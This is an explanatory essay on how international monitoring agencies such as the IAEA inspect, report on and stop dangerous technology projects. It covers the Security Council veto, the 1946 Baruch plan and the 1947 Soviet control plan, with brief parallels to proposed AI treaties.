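# Enforcement powers of international bodies that monitor dangerous technology projects

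## Monitoring agencies, political bodies and the veto

International monitoring agencies check that states, and the firms and laboratories on their territory, keep to agreed limits on a dangerous technology. Their staff collect declarations and compare them with what they find on site visits. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which accounts for nuclear material, seals it and inspects it so that nobody diverts it to weapons. These checks are called safeguards. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague does comparable work in the chemical industry, and several recent draft treaties would set up a similar agency for the most capable AI systems.

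The designers of a monitoring agency must decide who may stop a forbidden activity once an inspector finds it, and how soon. Inspectors usually have no authority to stop it themselves. They record what they saw, the agency passes the record to its member states, and a political body, meaning a council of states, decides what follows. In the gravest cases that body is the United Nations Security Council, where any one of five states can veto a measure that has enough votes to pass. The United States and the Soviet Union quarrelled over the veto from 1946 to 1948, when they tried and failed to agree on international control of atomic energy. The drafters of AI treaties face much the same choice.

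### Four powers

An agency may hold any of four powers. Inspection is the right to enter a site, examine equipment, take samples and read records. Reporting is the right to pass on what the inspectors learned. An interim stop order is a temporary, binding order to halt an activity, issued before a political body or a court has decided the case. Enforcement is the power to compel compliance or impose punishment after a finding of breach, through loss of rights under the treaty, sanctions or, as a last resort, force.

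A report states facts, such as that the seal on a store had been cut, that centrifuges were running in the next hall, and that the state had declared neither. A finding of breach is a formal conclusion that such facts put a state or a project in violation of the agreement. Reaching that conclusion requires interpreting the treaty and hearing the state's explanation, and treaties often attach consequences to it. Governments are therefore more careful about who may make a finding of breach than about who may report the facts.

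An interim stop order requires only a suspicion serious enough to act on, whereas a punishment requires a finding of breach. The order holds the project where it is until the case is decided, and should then lapse or be replaced by a permanent measure. It can still feel like a punishment to the operator who has to switch off the machines, and may cost as much.

A state may lawfully ignore a recommendation but not a binding order. For example, the IAEA had required Iran to suspend the disputed parts of its nuclear programme, but suspension became a legal obligation only in July 2006, when the Security Council adopted resolution 1696 in order to "make mandatory the suspension required by the IAEA". *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force*, a chapter of *The UN Security Council and International Law*, cites these words as proof that the Council meant to impose a binding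 obligation. Any of the Council's five permanent members could have vetoed the resolution.

### How the Security Council votes

The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 27 of the United Nations Charter, procedural decisions need nine votes from any members. All other decisions need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", a clause in Article 27(3) that gives those members their veto.

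The Security Council had eleven members and needed seven votes for a decision until the amendments that the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* dates to 31 August 1965. The six elected members could not reach seven votes on their own, so every decision needed at least one permanent member in favour. There are now ten elected members, who can supply all nine of the votes required, provided that no permanent member votes against.

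That proviso depends on how one counts abstentions. Read literally, Article 27(3) seems to require all five permanent members to vote in favour, and South Africa argued for roughly that reading when it challenged a resolution on which two of them had abstained. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), an advisory opinion on Namibia. It held that, by long and uniform practice, a permanent member that wants to block a resolution has to vote against it. Resolution 2504 passed in 2020 with only one permanent member in favour and the other four abstaining, according to *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, a page on the website that accompanies the handbook *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*.

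The UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) counts a permanent member's negative vote as a veto only if the draft had otherwise won enough support. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, on the handbook's website, describes a case in which the United States and Australia opposed a draft and five members abstained. That left only eight votes in favour, one too few, so the American vote did not count as a veto. Any seven members can defeat a measure in this way by withholding their votes.

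Article 27(3) also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only on decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and under one provision on regional settlement. *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council, points out that the rule does not cover Chapter VII, which deals with coercive measures such as sanctions. Even where the rule applies, members have rarely observed it since 1960, and the International Court of Justice held that it operates only once the Council has determined that a dispute exists and who the parties are. So if inspectors caught a permanent member or its ally running a forbidden project, that member could veto the sanctions.

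The four governments that sponsored the UN's founding conference argued in a 1945 joint statement, quoted by Security Council Report, that no permanent member could be expected to accept a duty to act on a decision it had not agreed to. The case for the veto is reasonable. Enforcement might require the great powers' own armed forces, the League of Nations had faltered without the United States, and keeping all five permanent members in the UN required giving them a veto. The veto also let them restrain one another before a vote turned into a conflict between them. The League's rule had been broader, since any member of its Council could block action.

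According to Security Council Report, the five permanent members had cast 320 vetoes against 264 draft resolutions and amendments by the end of 2025. The Soviet Union and Russia cast 155 of them and the United States 94. France and the United Kingdom have cast none since December 1989. Vetoes blocked seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986. These totals probably understate the veto's effect, because a sponsor who expects a veto may never put the draft to a vote.

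Changing the veto rule would take a Charter amendment, which all five permanent members must ratify. The "Uniting for Peace" procedure, which the General Assembly adopted in 1950 during the Korean War, is a weaker alternative. Nine members of the Security Council can refer a deadlocked matter to the Assembly, and no veto applies because the referral is procedural. The Assembly can then recommend collective measures by a two-thirds majority, but it cannot oblige any state to take them or the operator of a forbidden project to stop.

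### What the Council may order

Under Article 39, in Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, the Security Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace* treats this determination as a condition of any enforcement measure. Whether a state has broken an arms-control agreement is a separate question. A state can break its safeguards agreement without threatening anybody, and a weapons project can threaten the peace even if the state has signed no agreement that forbids it. An agency's finding of breach, however well supported, therefore does not replace the Council's determination.

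Once it has made that determination, the Council may make recommendations or decide on measures to be taken. Article 41 allows measures short of force, such as interrupting trade, transport and communications or severing diplomatic relations. Article 42 allows action by air, sea or land forces, including a blockade, if the Council considers that such measures would be inadequate or if they have already failed, so it need not try sanctions first. Under Article 25 all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, which distinguishes these measures from anything the General Assembly can adopt.

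Article 40 is the closest thing in the Charter to an interim stop. Before it recommends or decides anything under Article 39, the Council may "call upon the parties concerned" to comply with provisional measures to keep the situation from getting worse. These measures do not affect the parties' rights or claims, and the Council must take account of any failure to comply.

Lawyers have disagreed over whether such a call is binding. "Call upon" is normally the language of a request, and Article 39 mentions Articles 41 and 42 but not Article 40. But Article 40 would add little if it allowed only requests, because the Council can already make those under Chapter VI. *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force* favours the view that such calls are binding, mainly because of the Council's practice. In July 1948 the Council "ordered" a ceasefire in Palestine under Article 40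 and gave the parties in Jerusalem twenty-four hours to comply. It cited the same Article when it demanded a ceasefire between Iran and Iraq in 1987 and Iraq's withdrawal from Kuwait in 1990. The dispute matters less because a Council with the votes for a binding measure can use Article 41 instead.

The twenty-four hours show that the Council can act quickly when its permanent members allow it, but the Iranian case shows that a provisional measure can last for years. The suspension became mandatory in July 2006, sanctions under Article 41 followed that December when Iran did not comply, and the resolution that provided for Iran's release from the obligation came only in July 2015, nine years after the suspension became mandatory. The same chapter, however, describes Article 40 measures as immediate steps to take while the Council deliberates. It also acknowledges that almost any provisional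 measure arguably harms one side, even though the Charter provides that such measures leave the parties' claims untouched. An agency with its own power to stop work would face the same complaint.

For a monitoring agency, though, the larger difficulty is the vote. An order to pause under Article 40 is not a procedural matter, so Article 27(3) applies in full. Because the order falls under Chapter VII, a Council member that is party to the dispute does not have to abstain. The Charter distinguishes between holding a situation still and punishing somebody for it, but an order to pause and any later sanctions need the same majority, and a permanent member can veto either.

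### Three places for a veto

A permanent member of the Security Council can use its veto to block an investigation before it begins. The United Nations' *Article 27*, a study of the Council's voting practice, describes a draft resolution of September 1946 that would have set up a commission to investigate a Ukrainian complaint against Greece. One permanent member's vote defeated it. In May 1948, nine of the Council's eleven members voted for a sub-committee to hear evidence on events in Czechoslovakia, but the proposal failed because one of the two votes against it came from a permanent member.

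Supporters of the Czechoslovak draft had called it procedural because the Charter lists the creation of subsidiary bodies under the heading "Procedure". Opponents replied that the sub-committee would investigate, and that the sponsors' 1945 statement had classed investigations as non-procedural. Under that statement, the decision on whether a matter is procedural is itself subject to veto, so a permanent member could first vote that a matter was not procedural and then veto it. Diplomats call this the double veto. It worked three times between 1946 and 1948 but failed in 1950, when the Council's president declared a proposal procedural over a permanent member's negative vote and his ruling stood.

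An agency whose own treaty grants it inspection rights does not need the Council's permission for each visit. However, the treaty may still require a political body to approve some inspections, typically the contested ones.

Some treaties let an agency's governing board find a breach by majority vote, with no veto. If the case then goes to the Security Council, the determination under Article 39 becomes a second finding, which a permanent member can veto. The Council has sometimes avoided this problem by omitting the determination. Resolution 1696, for example, mentioned proliferation risks in Iran but did not declare a threat to the peace. *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force* accepts that a determination may have been implicit in that resolution, but maintains that the Council should make one before it uses any part of Chapter VII.

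The last place a veto can apply is the response, meaning sanctions, force or a binding order to stop. Inspectors can still enter, the agency can still publish, and everyone may agree on what happened, but the work continues. The table shows how a veto in each place affects each of the four powers.

| Power | Veto over opening an inspection | Veto over the finding of breach | Veto over the response |
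|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Keeps inspectors off the site | No effect on visits already agreed | No direct effect |
| Reporting | Leaves only declarations and outside evidence to report | Facts still go out, without a formal conclusion | No direct effect |
| Interim stop | Removes much of the evidence for an order | Blocks the order only if it must wait for a finding | Blocks the order if the political body gives it, but not if the agency does |
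| Enforcement | Leaves little to act on | Blocks it wherever the treaty requires a finding first | Blocks it outright |

A treaty's wording matters most for interim stops. If it lets the agency order a stop on reasonable suspicion, a veto over the finding or the response cannot prevent the stop, though the veto may still determine what happens afterwards.

### Nuclear, chemical and AI projects

The same question comes up in all three fields because their projects are similar. The work goes on at particular sites under a government's protection, it may harm people far outside that country, and the states best able to run the largest projects include permanent members of the Security Council. The fields differ a good deal in speed and visibility.

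Making fissile material for a bomb generally takes months or years in specialised plants, and inspectors can weigh the material, seal it and detect traces of it. Even a late enforcement order can therefore still apply to uranium in storage. Chemical weapons work is harder to detect because ordinary industrial plants can make some of the ingredients, often in short batches, and an operator may be able to clean the vessels before inspectors arrive.

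A large data centre is difficult to hide because of its size and its demand for electricity, but from outside the building, a forbidden training run (the computation that produces an AI model) looks much like permitted work on the same chips. A large run may last weeks or months. An order to stop it has to arrive before it ends, because the finished model is a file that someone can copy and move quickly. An AI agency that could only report would also be sending its reports to a Security Council with little settled practice in the field. Security Council Report describes the Council's engagement with AI since 2023 as sporadic, uneven and politically contested.

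## The American plan of 1946: punishment without a veto

In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed putting the atomic industry under an international authority. In March, a board of consultants to the State Department recommended that the authority own and run the dangerous plants, so that it would seldom have to ask anyone to stop dangerous work. The financier Bernard Baruch kept most of this design when he presented the plan to the United Nations in June, but he added punishment that no great power could veto.

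### Why the consultants gave up on inspection

The board consisted of David Lilienthal, who had come from the Tennessee Valley Authority, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives. It answered to a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, so historians call its work the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that they had started by looking for a way to make inspection provide security, but had come to agree unanimously that inspecting nationally owned plants could not provide it.

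Barnard and colleagues argued that producing atomic power and producing bombs require much the same work for most of the process. Both involve mining uranium, purifying it and turning it into concentrated nuclear fuel. A treaty that outlaws only the weapon therefore lets each state keep most of a weapons programme as long as it promises not to finish it. Because an attacker could build the bomb in secret and use it without warning, they expected fear of cheating to destroy confidence in the treaty.

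Inspection alone was unlikely to substitute for trust. The consultants took advice from a technical committee of the Manhattan District, the army organisation that had built the bomb, and concluded that every stage of every route from ore to weapon would need some control. Inspectors would also have to know as much about the plants as the operators did. An agency that only inspected would do no research of its own, so it would fall behind the science and be unable to search intelligently for a factory that worked on an unfamiliar principle.

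Barnard and colleagues gave more weight to the people involved. They cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which separates uranium isotopes, would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to question staff of every rank as well as read the meters, and someone would have to keep track of where scientists worked. Able people would not want the job, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". The host population would resent the foreigners, Americans probably as much as anyone, and sooner or later an official would obstruct, threaten or bribe an inspector. The host government would also see each visit as a sign that others doubted its word. A government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a reason to cheat first.

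The staffing forecast was too pessimistic, since the IAEA has inspected nationally controlled enrichment plants with far smaller teams. The argument about rivalry is stronger, because a state that lawfully owns an enrichment plant remains a short step from a weapon however well inspectors count the uranium, and its neighbours know this. The consultants called inspection a vital component of any system, but they wanted to reduce the number of things that needed inspecting.

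### What ownership does to enforcement

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* started from the principle that nations must not be free to carry on intrinsically dangerous activities. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control uranium from the mine onwards and run the plants that made material for bombs. Less dangerous work, including most research, would stay in national and private hands. The authority would also do research and develop peaceful uses of atomic energy, partly so that good scientists would want to work for it.

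The scheme was practicable because atomic energy depended on uranium. According to Barnard and colleagues, uranium was the only natural substance that could maintain a chain reaction, and thorium, the other useful metal, needed uranium to start one. An authority that controlled uranium would therefore control the whole field.

Giving the authority sole ownership of separation plants also reduces what an inspector has to prove. Finding a national plant is enough to establish a violation, whatever its purpose, whereas if states may own such plants, the inspector must work out what the owner intends to do with the product. The consultants wanted "unambiguous and reliable danger signals" that came early enough for other nations, alone or together, to respond.

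A government could still send soldiers to seize an international plant on its own soil. The consultants did not expect the authority to be able to fight them off, so they relied on spreading plants and stockpiles among several countries. A state that seized its share would then gain no lead over the others. The seizure would also reveal the state's intentions, because the state could not explain it as an accident or a misreading of the rules.

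The authority would not need an interim stop order for plants it ran itself. Its manager could shut down a reactor on suspicion alone, without a finding of breach or a Security Council vote. A government that wanted to keep the reactor running would have to seize it by force, which would give the warning the plan was meant to produce. This arrangement is stronger than any power to issue orders to someone else's plant, because it does not depend on another operator's compliance.

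It does nothing, however, about a secret plant, which the authority would have to find before persuading somebody to act. The consultants left the response to a seizure or a secret plant to the other nations, and Baruch objected to that omission.

### What Baruch added

President Truman had appointed Baruch to represent the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission. The General Assembly had created the commission in January 1946, and it consisted of the Security Council members and Canada. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the episode for present-day technology policy, describes Baruch as adopting the consultants' report with important modifications. The modification that drew the most attention concerned punishment.

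In his speech to the Commission on 14 June 1946, Baruch said there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for a short list of offences, with punishment as immediate and certain as possible. The offences included possessing an atomic bomb illegally, separating material for one, seizing the authority's property, wilfully interfering with its work and running a dangerous project without its licence. He said he was concerned with the veto only as it affected atomic energy.

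Baruch wanted to remove the veto over punishment because a state that broke the treaty might have a bomb before the Security Council had finished discussing what to do, and might itself hold a veto there. He also thought that Americans would not give up their bombs in return for a system that only warned of violations. The Soviet Union answered a few days later with its own plan, which kept the veto.

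### The First Report on the veto

On 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted its First Report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet representative had refused to discuss the draft. Poland's delegate saw no use in any report until the permanent members agreed on principle.

The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) deals with the veto in two places. The first concerns the agency's daily work, on which the Council's unanimity rule was to have no bearing. No government was to have the power, by veto or otherwise, "to obstruct the course of control or inspection", so none could have vetoed the opening of an inspection.

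In the other passage, on punishment, the Commission wrote that once the treaty had defined which violations were international crimes and fixed the measures against them, "there shall be no legal right, by 'veto' or otherwise" that protected a wilful violator from the consequences. It added that the punishment clauses would be ineffectual if a state that had signed voluntarily could cancel them with its veto.

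The Working Committee, on which all twelve Commission members sat, failed to agree on Mexico's proposed clause on the agency's work or on the paragraphs about punishment. Its chairman, Manuel Sandoval Vallarta, recorded that the words "by veto or otherwise" were especially in dispute, but the full Commission kept them.

The punishment clause limits who may block a penalty, but the report does not identify who would carry one out. The UN Atomic Energy Commission recommended "swift and certain" procedures, whether judicial or of some other kind, for establishing and punishing violations, with penalties for persons as well as nations. In a serious case, the agency was to report at once to the parties, the General Assembly and the Security Council. The Commission still had to study the agency's relations with the UN's organs. The Commission's terms of reference also forbade it to infringe on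 those organs' responsibilities, which left it little room to move enforcement out of the Security Council.

The report was far more definite about the agency's control over plants. One important consideration was the material balance, which compares the material entering a plant with what leaves and what remains inside. The Commission trusted this account, backed by inspection, at mines and refineries, but not at isotope separation plants, reactors or the chemical plants that extract plutonium. This was one reason it wanted the agency to manage the separation and extraction plants and, in some cases, the reactors. It also thought the work itself was dangerous enough to require management by the agency, even if the accounting improved.

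| Facility | Control in the First Report | What the agency could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium and thorium mines and mills | Inspection and guards, with independent weighing and analysis | The findings give it no shutdown power |
| Refineries, chemical and metallurgical plants | Inspection and guards | It could require a shutdown for clean-up and accounting |
| Isotope separation plants | Management by the agency | Any operation, through its own manager |
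| Larger reactors | Licensing, inspection, supervision or management, depending on size and fuel | Any operation where it was the manager |
| Plutonium extraction plants, except those of small research reactors | Management by the agency | Any operation, through its own manager |
| Small research reactors | Licences and periodic inspection | Work that needed its licence |

The right to shut a refinery is the closest the plan comes to an interim stop order against a plant that somebody else runs. The shutdowns were meant only to let inspectors measure the material, which cannot be accounted for exactly while it is moving through pipes and vessels. The Commission allowed them "at appropriate times", whether or not inspectors suspected anything. An inspector who doubted the figures could presumably have used the same power, and the operator would have found it hard to tell this from a routine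 shutdown.

The Commission also dropped the consultants' requirement that the agency own mines and ore still in the ground. It judged that making a bomb in secret would be almost impossible to detect, so the agency had to prevent anyone from accumulating the fuel.

### Could the agency act before the Council?

The Commission drafted the agency's powers in more detail in its Second Report, which it adopted in September 1947. The Soviet Union voted against the report and Poland abstained, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *United Nations Atomic Energy News* (1947). The agency would own nuclear fuel, run the dangerous plants, and license the less dangerous ones that nations kept. Its quotas would limit how much material anyone mined or made.

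The agency was to impose some penalties itself. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949) has an entry for sanctions and punishments "applied by international control agency". The pages listed there also cover licences or regulations for mines, refineries and plants classed as non-dangerous, so the agency's sanctions were probably those of a licensing office, such as suspending a licence or withholding material. A licensing office can use such powers quickly, and if no government had a veto over the agency's work, an operator could not have relied on a friendly government on the Security Council to block them.

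That would have been a real sanction for a state that had signed the treaty and wanted to keep its reactors supplied. It would have mattered much less to a government that had decided to build a bomb and no longer cared about its licence. The agency's inspectors also faced limits. The same index refers to warrants, from a court or another body, for searches of private or restricted places, though military reservations were not exempt from inspection.

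The American plan thus gave the agency strong powers to stop work in its own plants and some power over plants it licensed, but no means of stopping a government that had expelled it.

### A vote without a veto, and no army

Suppose the treaty had come into force and, a few years later, a great power had expelled the agency's staff and occupied its reactors. The other members of the Security Council could have voted for punishment over that power's objection, but someone would still have had to deal with the reactors. A trade embargo would have taken months or years to hurt, and the state might have had its bombs by then. Stopping it sooner would have meant attacking a great power's territory.

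The United Nations had no forces of its own to do this. In a resolution of 14 December 1946, which the UN Atomic Energy Commission reproduced in its First Report, the General Assembly urged the Security Council to speed up the placing of armed forces at its disposal under Article 43 of the Charter, but member states never concluded the agreements that article required. Punishment would have depended on the American army and air force and on whoever chose to join them. Whether the United States fought would have depended on its willingness to start a third world war, and hardly at all on whether the Soviet Union had a veto.

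Acheson reached much the same conclusion, writing in his memoirs that the promise of swift and sure punishment added nothing to the treaty and was almost certain to ruin any chance of Soviet acceptance. He thought the real safeguard was clear notice of a violation, after which other states could do what they judged possible. Historians have tended to agree that the clause had very little strategic value.

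They are right about a great power but may have judged too quickly about other states. Sanctions short of war can hurt a smaller state, and a permanent member could protect such a state with its veto at no risk to itself. In that case, taking away the veto would have removed the main obstacle to joint action.

A legal basis also matters to governments that are not leading the response, because it is easier for them to close their ports to a neighbour or let foreign aircraft cross their territory under a treaty that the violator itself signed. Without the clause, those who acted after a veto would have had to rely on self-defence. Article 51 of the Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and seizing a reactor is not obviously an armed attack. The UN Atomic Energy Commission tried to address this by observing that a violation might be grave enough to give rise to the right,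 but an agreed list of crimes and penalties would have been a stronger legal basis.

A permanent member that signed the American treaty would have promised not to use its veto in these cases, but it is uncertain how firm that promise would have been, because a treaty cannot rewrite the Charter. Under Article 103, members' obligations under the Charter prevail over their obligations under any other agreement, and the veto in Article 27(3) would still have applied. If a permanent member broke its promise, the president of the Council would have had no obvious right to ignore its negative vote. The treaty's parties could have avoided the problem by amending the Charter, which delegates discussed in 1946, or by agreeing to impose the penalties themselves without going through the Council. The First Report did not settle on either option.

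How much the clause harmed the negotiations is also disputable. Acheson thought it would wreck them, but Zaidi and Dafoe judge that their failure was overdetermined. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, the two powers had conflicting interests around the world, and by mid-1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had of international control. If that is right, a plan without Baruch's clause would probably have failed too.

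### The veto hidden in the stages

Critics said that the United States had kept a veto for itself while asking others to give theirs up. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, made a similar charge in a letter to Truman in July 1946. The plan would take effect in stages. Other countries would have to open their territory and declare their uranium early, while the United States would keep its bombs and its knowledge of how to make them until late in the process and could stop if it did not like how things were going.

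The letter that Acheson's committee sent with the consultants' report partly supports the charge. The committee noted that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the agency began work. The country would have to stop at some stage, but its government would make that decision itself, "under its constitutional processes", in light of the world situation. Barnard and colleagues also required that any plan leave a nation such as the United States relatively secure if the plan collapsed.

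The United States would disclose its secrets on a similar timetable. The first disclosures would give other governments what they needed to judge the proposal. Acheson's committee expected these to shorten a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme by at most a year. The United States would share most of the remaining scientific knowledge when the agency came into existence, industrial know-how when the agency was ready to run plants, and knowledge of how to build the bomb last.

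Baruch replied that the treaty would fix the stages in advance, so that the United States could not delay the process at will. The First Report likewise called for a schedule in the treaty, and it gave the Commission, which decided by majority, the power to declare one stage finished and the next begun. No member would have had a formal veto over that decision, but the United States, unlike the Soviet Union, could usually expect a majority in the Commission.

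Every government would also have had one open veto, since it could refuse to join. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* placed the creation of the authority after ratification by the various nations. The UN Atomic Energy Commission wanted the system to take effect only once the members necessary for its success had ratified the treaty. Even then, the Soviet Union could have obstructed a stage, for instance by shutting out the survey teams.

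But the two powers would have lost different things if the process broke down halfway. The Soviet Union could not have taken back what the surveyors had learned about its mines and factories, and American bombers might then have targeted those sites. The United States would have given away some science but kept its bombs. So it is fair to say that the United States would have held a "hidden veto" in practice, though not under the voting rules. A treaty could have weakened that veto by tying each disclosure to an American step of similar value, such as sealing part of the bomb stockpile. The Soviet government wanted the bombs destroyed first and the system of control set up afterward.

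## The Soviet plan of 1947: inspectors report, the Security Council decides

On 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko answered with a draft treaty that banned atomic weapons but made no provision for inspectors. A year later he proposed a second treaty, under which inspectors from an International Control Commission could enter atomic plants, weigh the material in them and investigate suspected violations. Only the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, could act against a violator.

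### A ban that each state would enforce at home

States that signed the 1946 draft would promise never to use atomic weapons, to ban their production and storage, and to destroy their own stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. A breach would count as a most serious international crime against humanity, and each government would have six months to pass a law punishing it severely. Gromyko summarised these terms for the Security Council in June 1948 (UN Security Council, *Official Records, Third Year, No. 85*, 1948).

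Enforcement would therefore have fallen to national courts. They might have dealt with a private firm or a disobedient official, but hardly with a government that had ordered the bomb and controlled the police and prosecutors. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French scientist who had advised his country's delegation to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, called this the very opposite of international inspection in his paper *A forerunner of the NPT?* (1986). He thought the draft amounted to unilateral disarmament by the United States.

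Gromyko rejected that reading on 31 July 1946, telling a private meeting of the Commission's control committee that the Soviet plan had always assumed the Security Council would act against violators, with sanctions if necessary. According to the NZ Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he added that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, since only co-operation among nations could guarantee control. The plan thus provided for enforcement by national courts and the Security Council, but not for anyone to report to the Council on activities inside a country.

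The Soviet position on inspectors changed that autumn. Molotov (1946), in *Cable Nos. 423-424, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]*, set out a plan for a special inspection body under the Security Council, and Stalin agreed to it. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, was then in New York. The plan had one commission for general disarmament and another for atomic energy. Only the atomic commission would be permanent, though Soviet delegates were not to draw attention to the difference.

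### What the control commission could do

Gromyko presented the atomic part of this scheme on 11 June 1947 as eight paragraphs of "basic provisions" for a future treaty. The first called for strict control over all mines and all atomic plants "simultaneously". The American Baruch Plan would have introduced control in stages, with surveyors reaching Soviet uranium deposits early. Gromyko later complained that it had a detailed programme for inspecting raw materials but no date for inspecting the plants that made nuclear fuel, most of which were American.

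The next three paragraphs set up the International Control Commission "within the framework of the Security Council", gave it its own inspectors, and left its exact rights and duties to a special convention. Gromyko took the quoted phrase from the General Assembly's resolution of 14 December 1946. In a February 1947 debate (UN Security Council, *Official Records, Second Year, No. 14*, 1947), he accused the Americans of replacing it with "within the framework of the United Nations". Warren Austin, the American delegate, answered by reading out more of the resolution, under which the control bodies would derive their powers from the treaties that created them. Both sides could therefore cite the resolution, which did not settle whether a treaty could let the agency act on its own.

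The control commission would have the same member states as the UN Atomic Energy Commission, write its own rules of procedure, and recruit its staff internationally. Goldschmidt reproduces the full text of the plan, and paragraphs 6 and 7 list the control commission's tasks and rights.

| Paragraphs | What the control commission could do | Where its power ended |
|---|---|---|
| 6(a)–(c), 7(a)–(c) | Enter any mine, plant or store; weigh and analyse material; check accounts; study production as far as control required | Inspection was to be periodic |
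| 6(d) | Check that operators followed the treaty's technical rules, and prescribe rules of technological control | No penalty for an operator who ignored them |
| 6(e), 7(d)–(e) | Collect data and ask any government for reports and explanations | No means of compelling an answer |
| 6(f) | Investigate suspected violations of the ban | No right to halt work in the meantime |
| 6(g), 7(f) | Make recommendations to governments | Governments could decline them |
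| 6(h), 7(g) | Recommend measures against violators to the Security Council | The Council decided |

Paragraph 6(d) comes closest to giving the control commission a power of command, because "prescribes" is stronger than "recommends". The commission might have used it to require a particular type of meter or way of keeping accounts. But if an operator later removed the meter, the commission could only complain to the government and then to the Security Council.

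Paragraph 6(h) covers measures for "prevention and suppression". Prevention could include an interim stop order that closed a plant before it had produced enough material for a bomb. But the control commission could only propose such an order to the Security Council, where a permanent member could veto it.

Under the plan's last paragraph, states would keep the right to unrestricted research on peaceful uses, and the control commission would have its own laboratories to keep its staff up to date. The laboratories partly addressed the American consultants' fear that inspectors who did no research would fall behind the people they were inspecting.

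### Why inspectors could visit but not stay

Sir Alexander Cadogan, the British delegate, sent Gromyko written questions on 11 August 1947. According to the newspaper report *Atomic Control*, a committee under the Foreign Office had drafted them. The British wanted to know whether a majority could impose minor sanctions, whether inspectors could visit plants that a government had not reported, and whether Moscow would accept a single treaty.

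Gromyko replied in early September, when the UN Atomic Energy Commission had almost finished its Second Report. NZPA-Reuter's *Atomic Weapon Control* summarised his answers. Periodic inspections did not have to follow a fixed timetable, because the control commission could order one whenever it saw a need. This mattered because an operator who knows the date of the next inspection can prepare for it. A special investigation could begin with a report from one or more governments or with the control commission's own conclusions, for example if the nuclear fuel on hand did not match the accounts.

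Soviet delegates refused continuous inspection because, they said, "it would cease to be inspection and become supervision and management". Their worry is understandable, since an inspector who watches every transfer of material will eventually object to one, and a cautious plant manager may then start asking for approval in advance. A week before presenting his plan, Gromyko had told the Security Council that foreign ownership and management were "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", and he did not want inspection to become a way of introducing them.

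Inspectors can watch a plant continuously while a national operator runs it, as IAEA inspectors have since done at large reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel. Without resident inspectors, an operator could remove material the day after a visit, and nobody would notice until the next one. The inspectors would then have to work out whether the shortfall was a theft or a measuring error before the control commission could write to the Security Council.

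### Majority votes inside the commission

The Soviet Union had at first wanted a veto over the inspectors as well. Time's *Veto?* reported that the Soviet delegate Andrei Vyshinsky insisted in late 1946 on a veto over their day-to-day activities. Molotov dropped this demand within weeks. In a cable of 1 December, Molotov (1946) reasoned that the convention did not need to mention a veto because it would contain only articles the Soviet Union had already accepted.

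A few days later Molotov announced the change to the General Assembly's political committee. He said that unanimity had "no relevance to the work of control" and that any attempt to prevent an inspection would violate the Security Council's decision. The British delegate Sir Hartley Shawcross welcomed this as an important concession, according to the newspaper report *Russia Seeking Unanimity*. Molotov still wanted unanimity when the Council adopted the control commission's regulations. A permanent member could therefore have used its veto at that stage to limit how inspectors worked, but not later to stop a particular visit.

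Gromyko confirmed this position on 14 February 1947, when he announced Soviet amendments to the UN Atomic Energy Commission's First Report. He told the UN Security Council that the control body could work under its own rules, "providing for the adoption of decisions, in appropriate cases, by the majority". Decisions on sanctions, however, would remain subject to Article 27 of the Charter, and so to the veto. In his answers to the British that September, he said the veto would apply even to minor sanctions.

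The Soviet Union accepted majority voting inside the control commission but kept the veto over punishment. The concession was substantial, because the Soviet Union and Poland would have held only two of the twelve seats, and the other members could have sent inspectors to a Soviet plant over their objections. It was also vague, because Gromyko did not list the "appropriate cases" in February, and the text of June 1947 left the voting rules to the control commission and the special convention. A Soviet negotiator could later have argued that an investigation of a permanent member was too serious for a majority vote.

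### The reporting-and-veto model

Gromyko's plan is an early and unusually clear example of what can be called the reporting-and-veto model. In this model, a treaty gives an agency its own inspectors and a right of entry, and no single state can veto an inspection. The agency can publish or pass on what it finds and recommend a response. Only a political body in which great powers hold a veto can order a project to stop, even temporarily, or punish those responsible.

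Under the Soviet plan, the control commission would have had to conclude that a state had committed a violation before recommending measures against it, but that conclusion would not have legally bound the Security Council. Members who disliked a recommendation could have reopened the factual findings, asked for another visit or voted against it.

Suppose that inspectors had found ten kilograms of plutonium missing from a Soviet plant, more than the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained. Under the Soviet plan, the control commission could have voted for a special investigation and asked the Soviet government for an explanation. The government might have blamed a measurement error. If a second set of measurements ruled that out, the commission could have recommended closing the plant, first to the Soviet government and then to the Security Council, where the Soviet delegate could have vetoed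 the proposal. The plant could have kept running throughout, since neither the inspectors nor the commission would have had the authority to close it, even temporarily.

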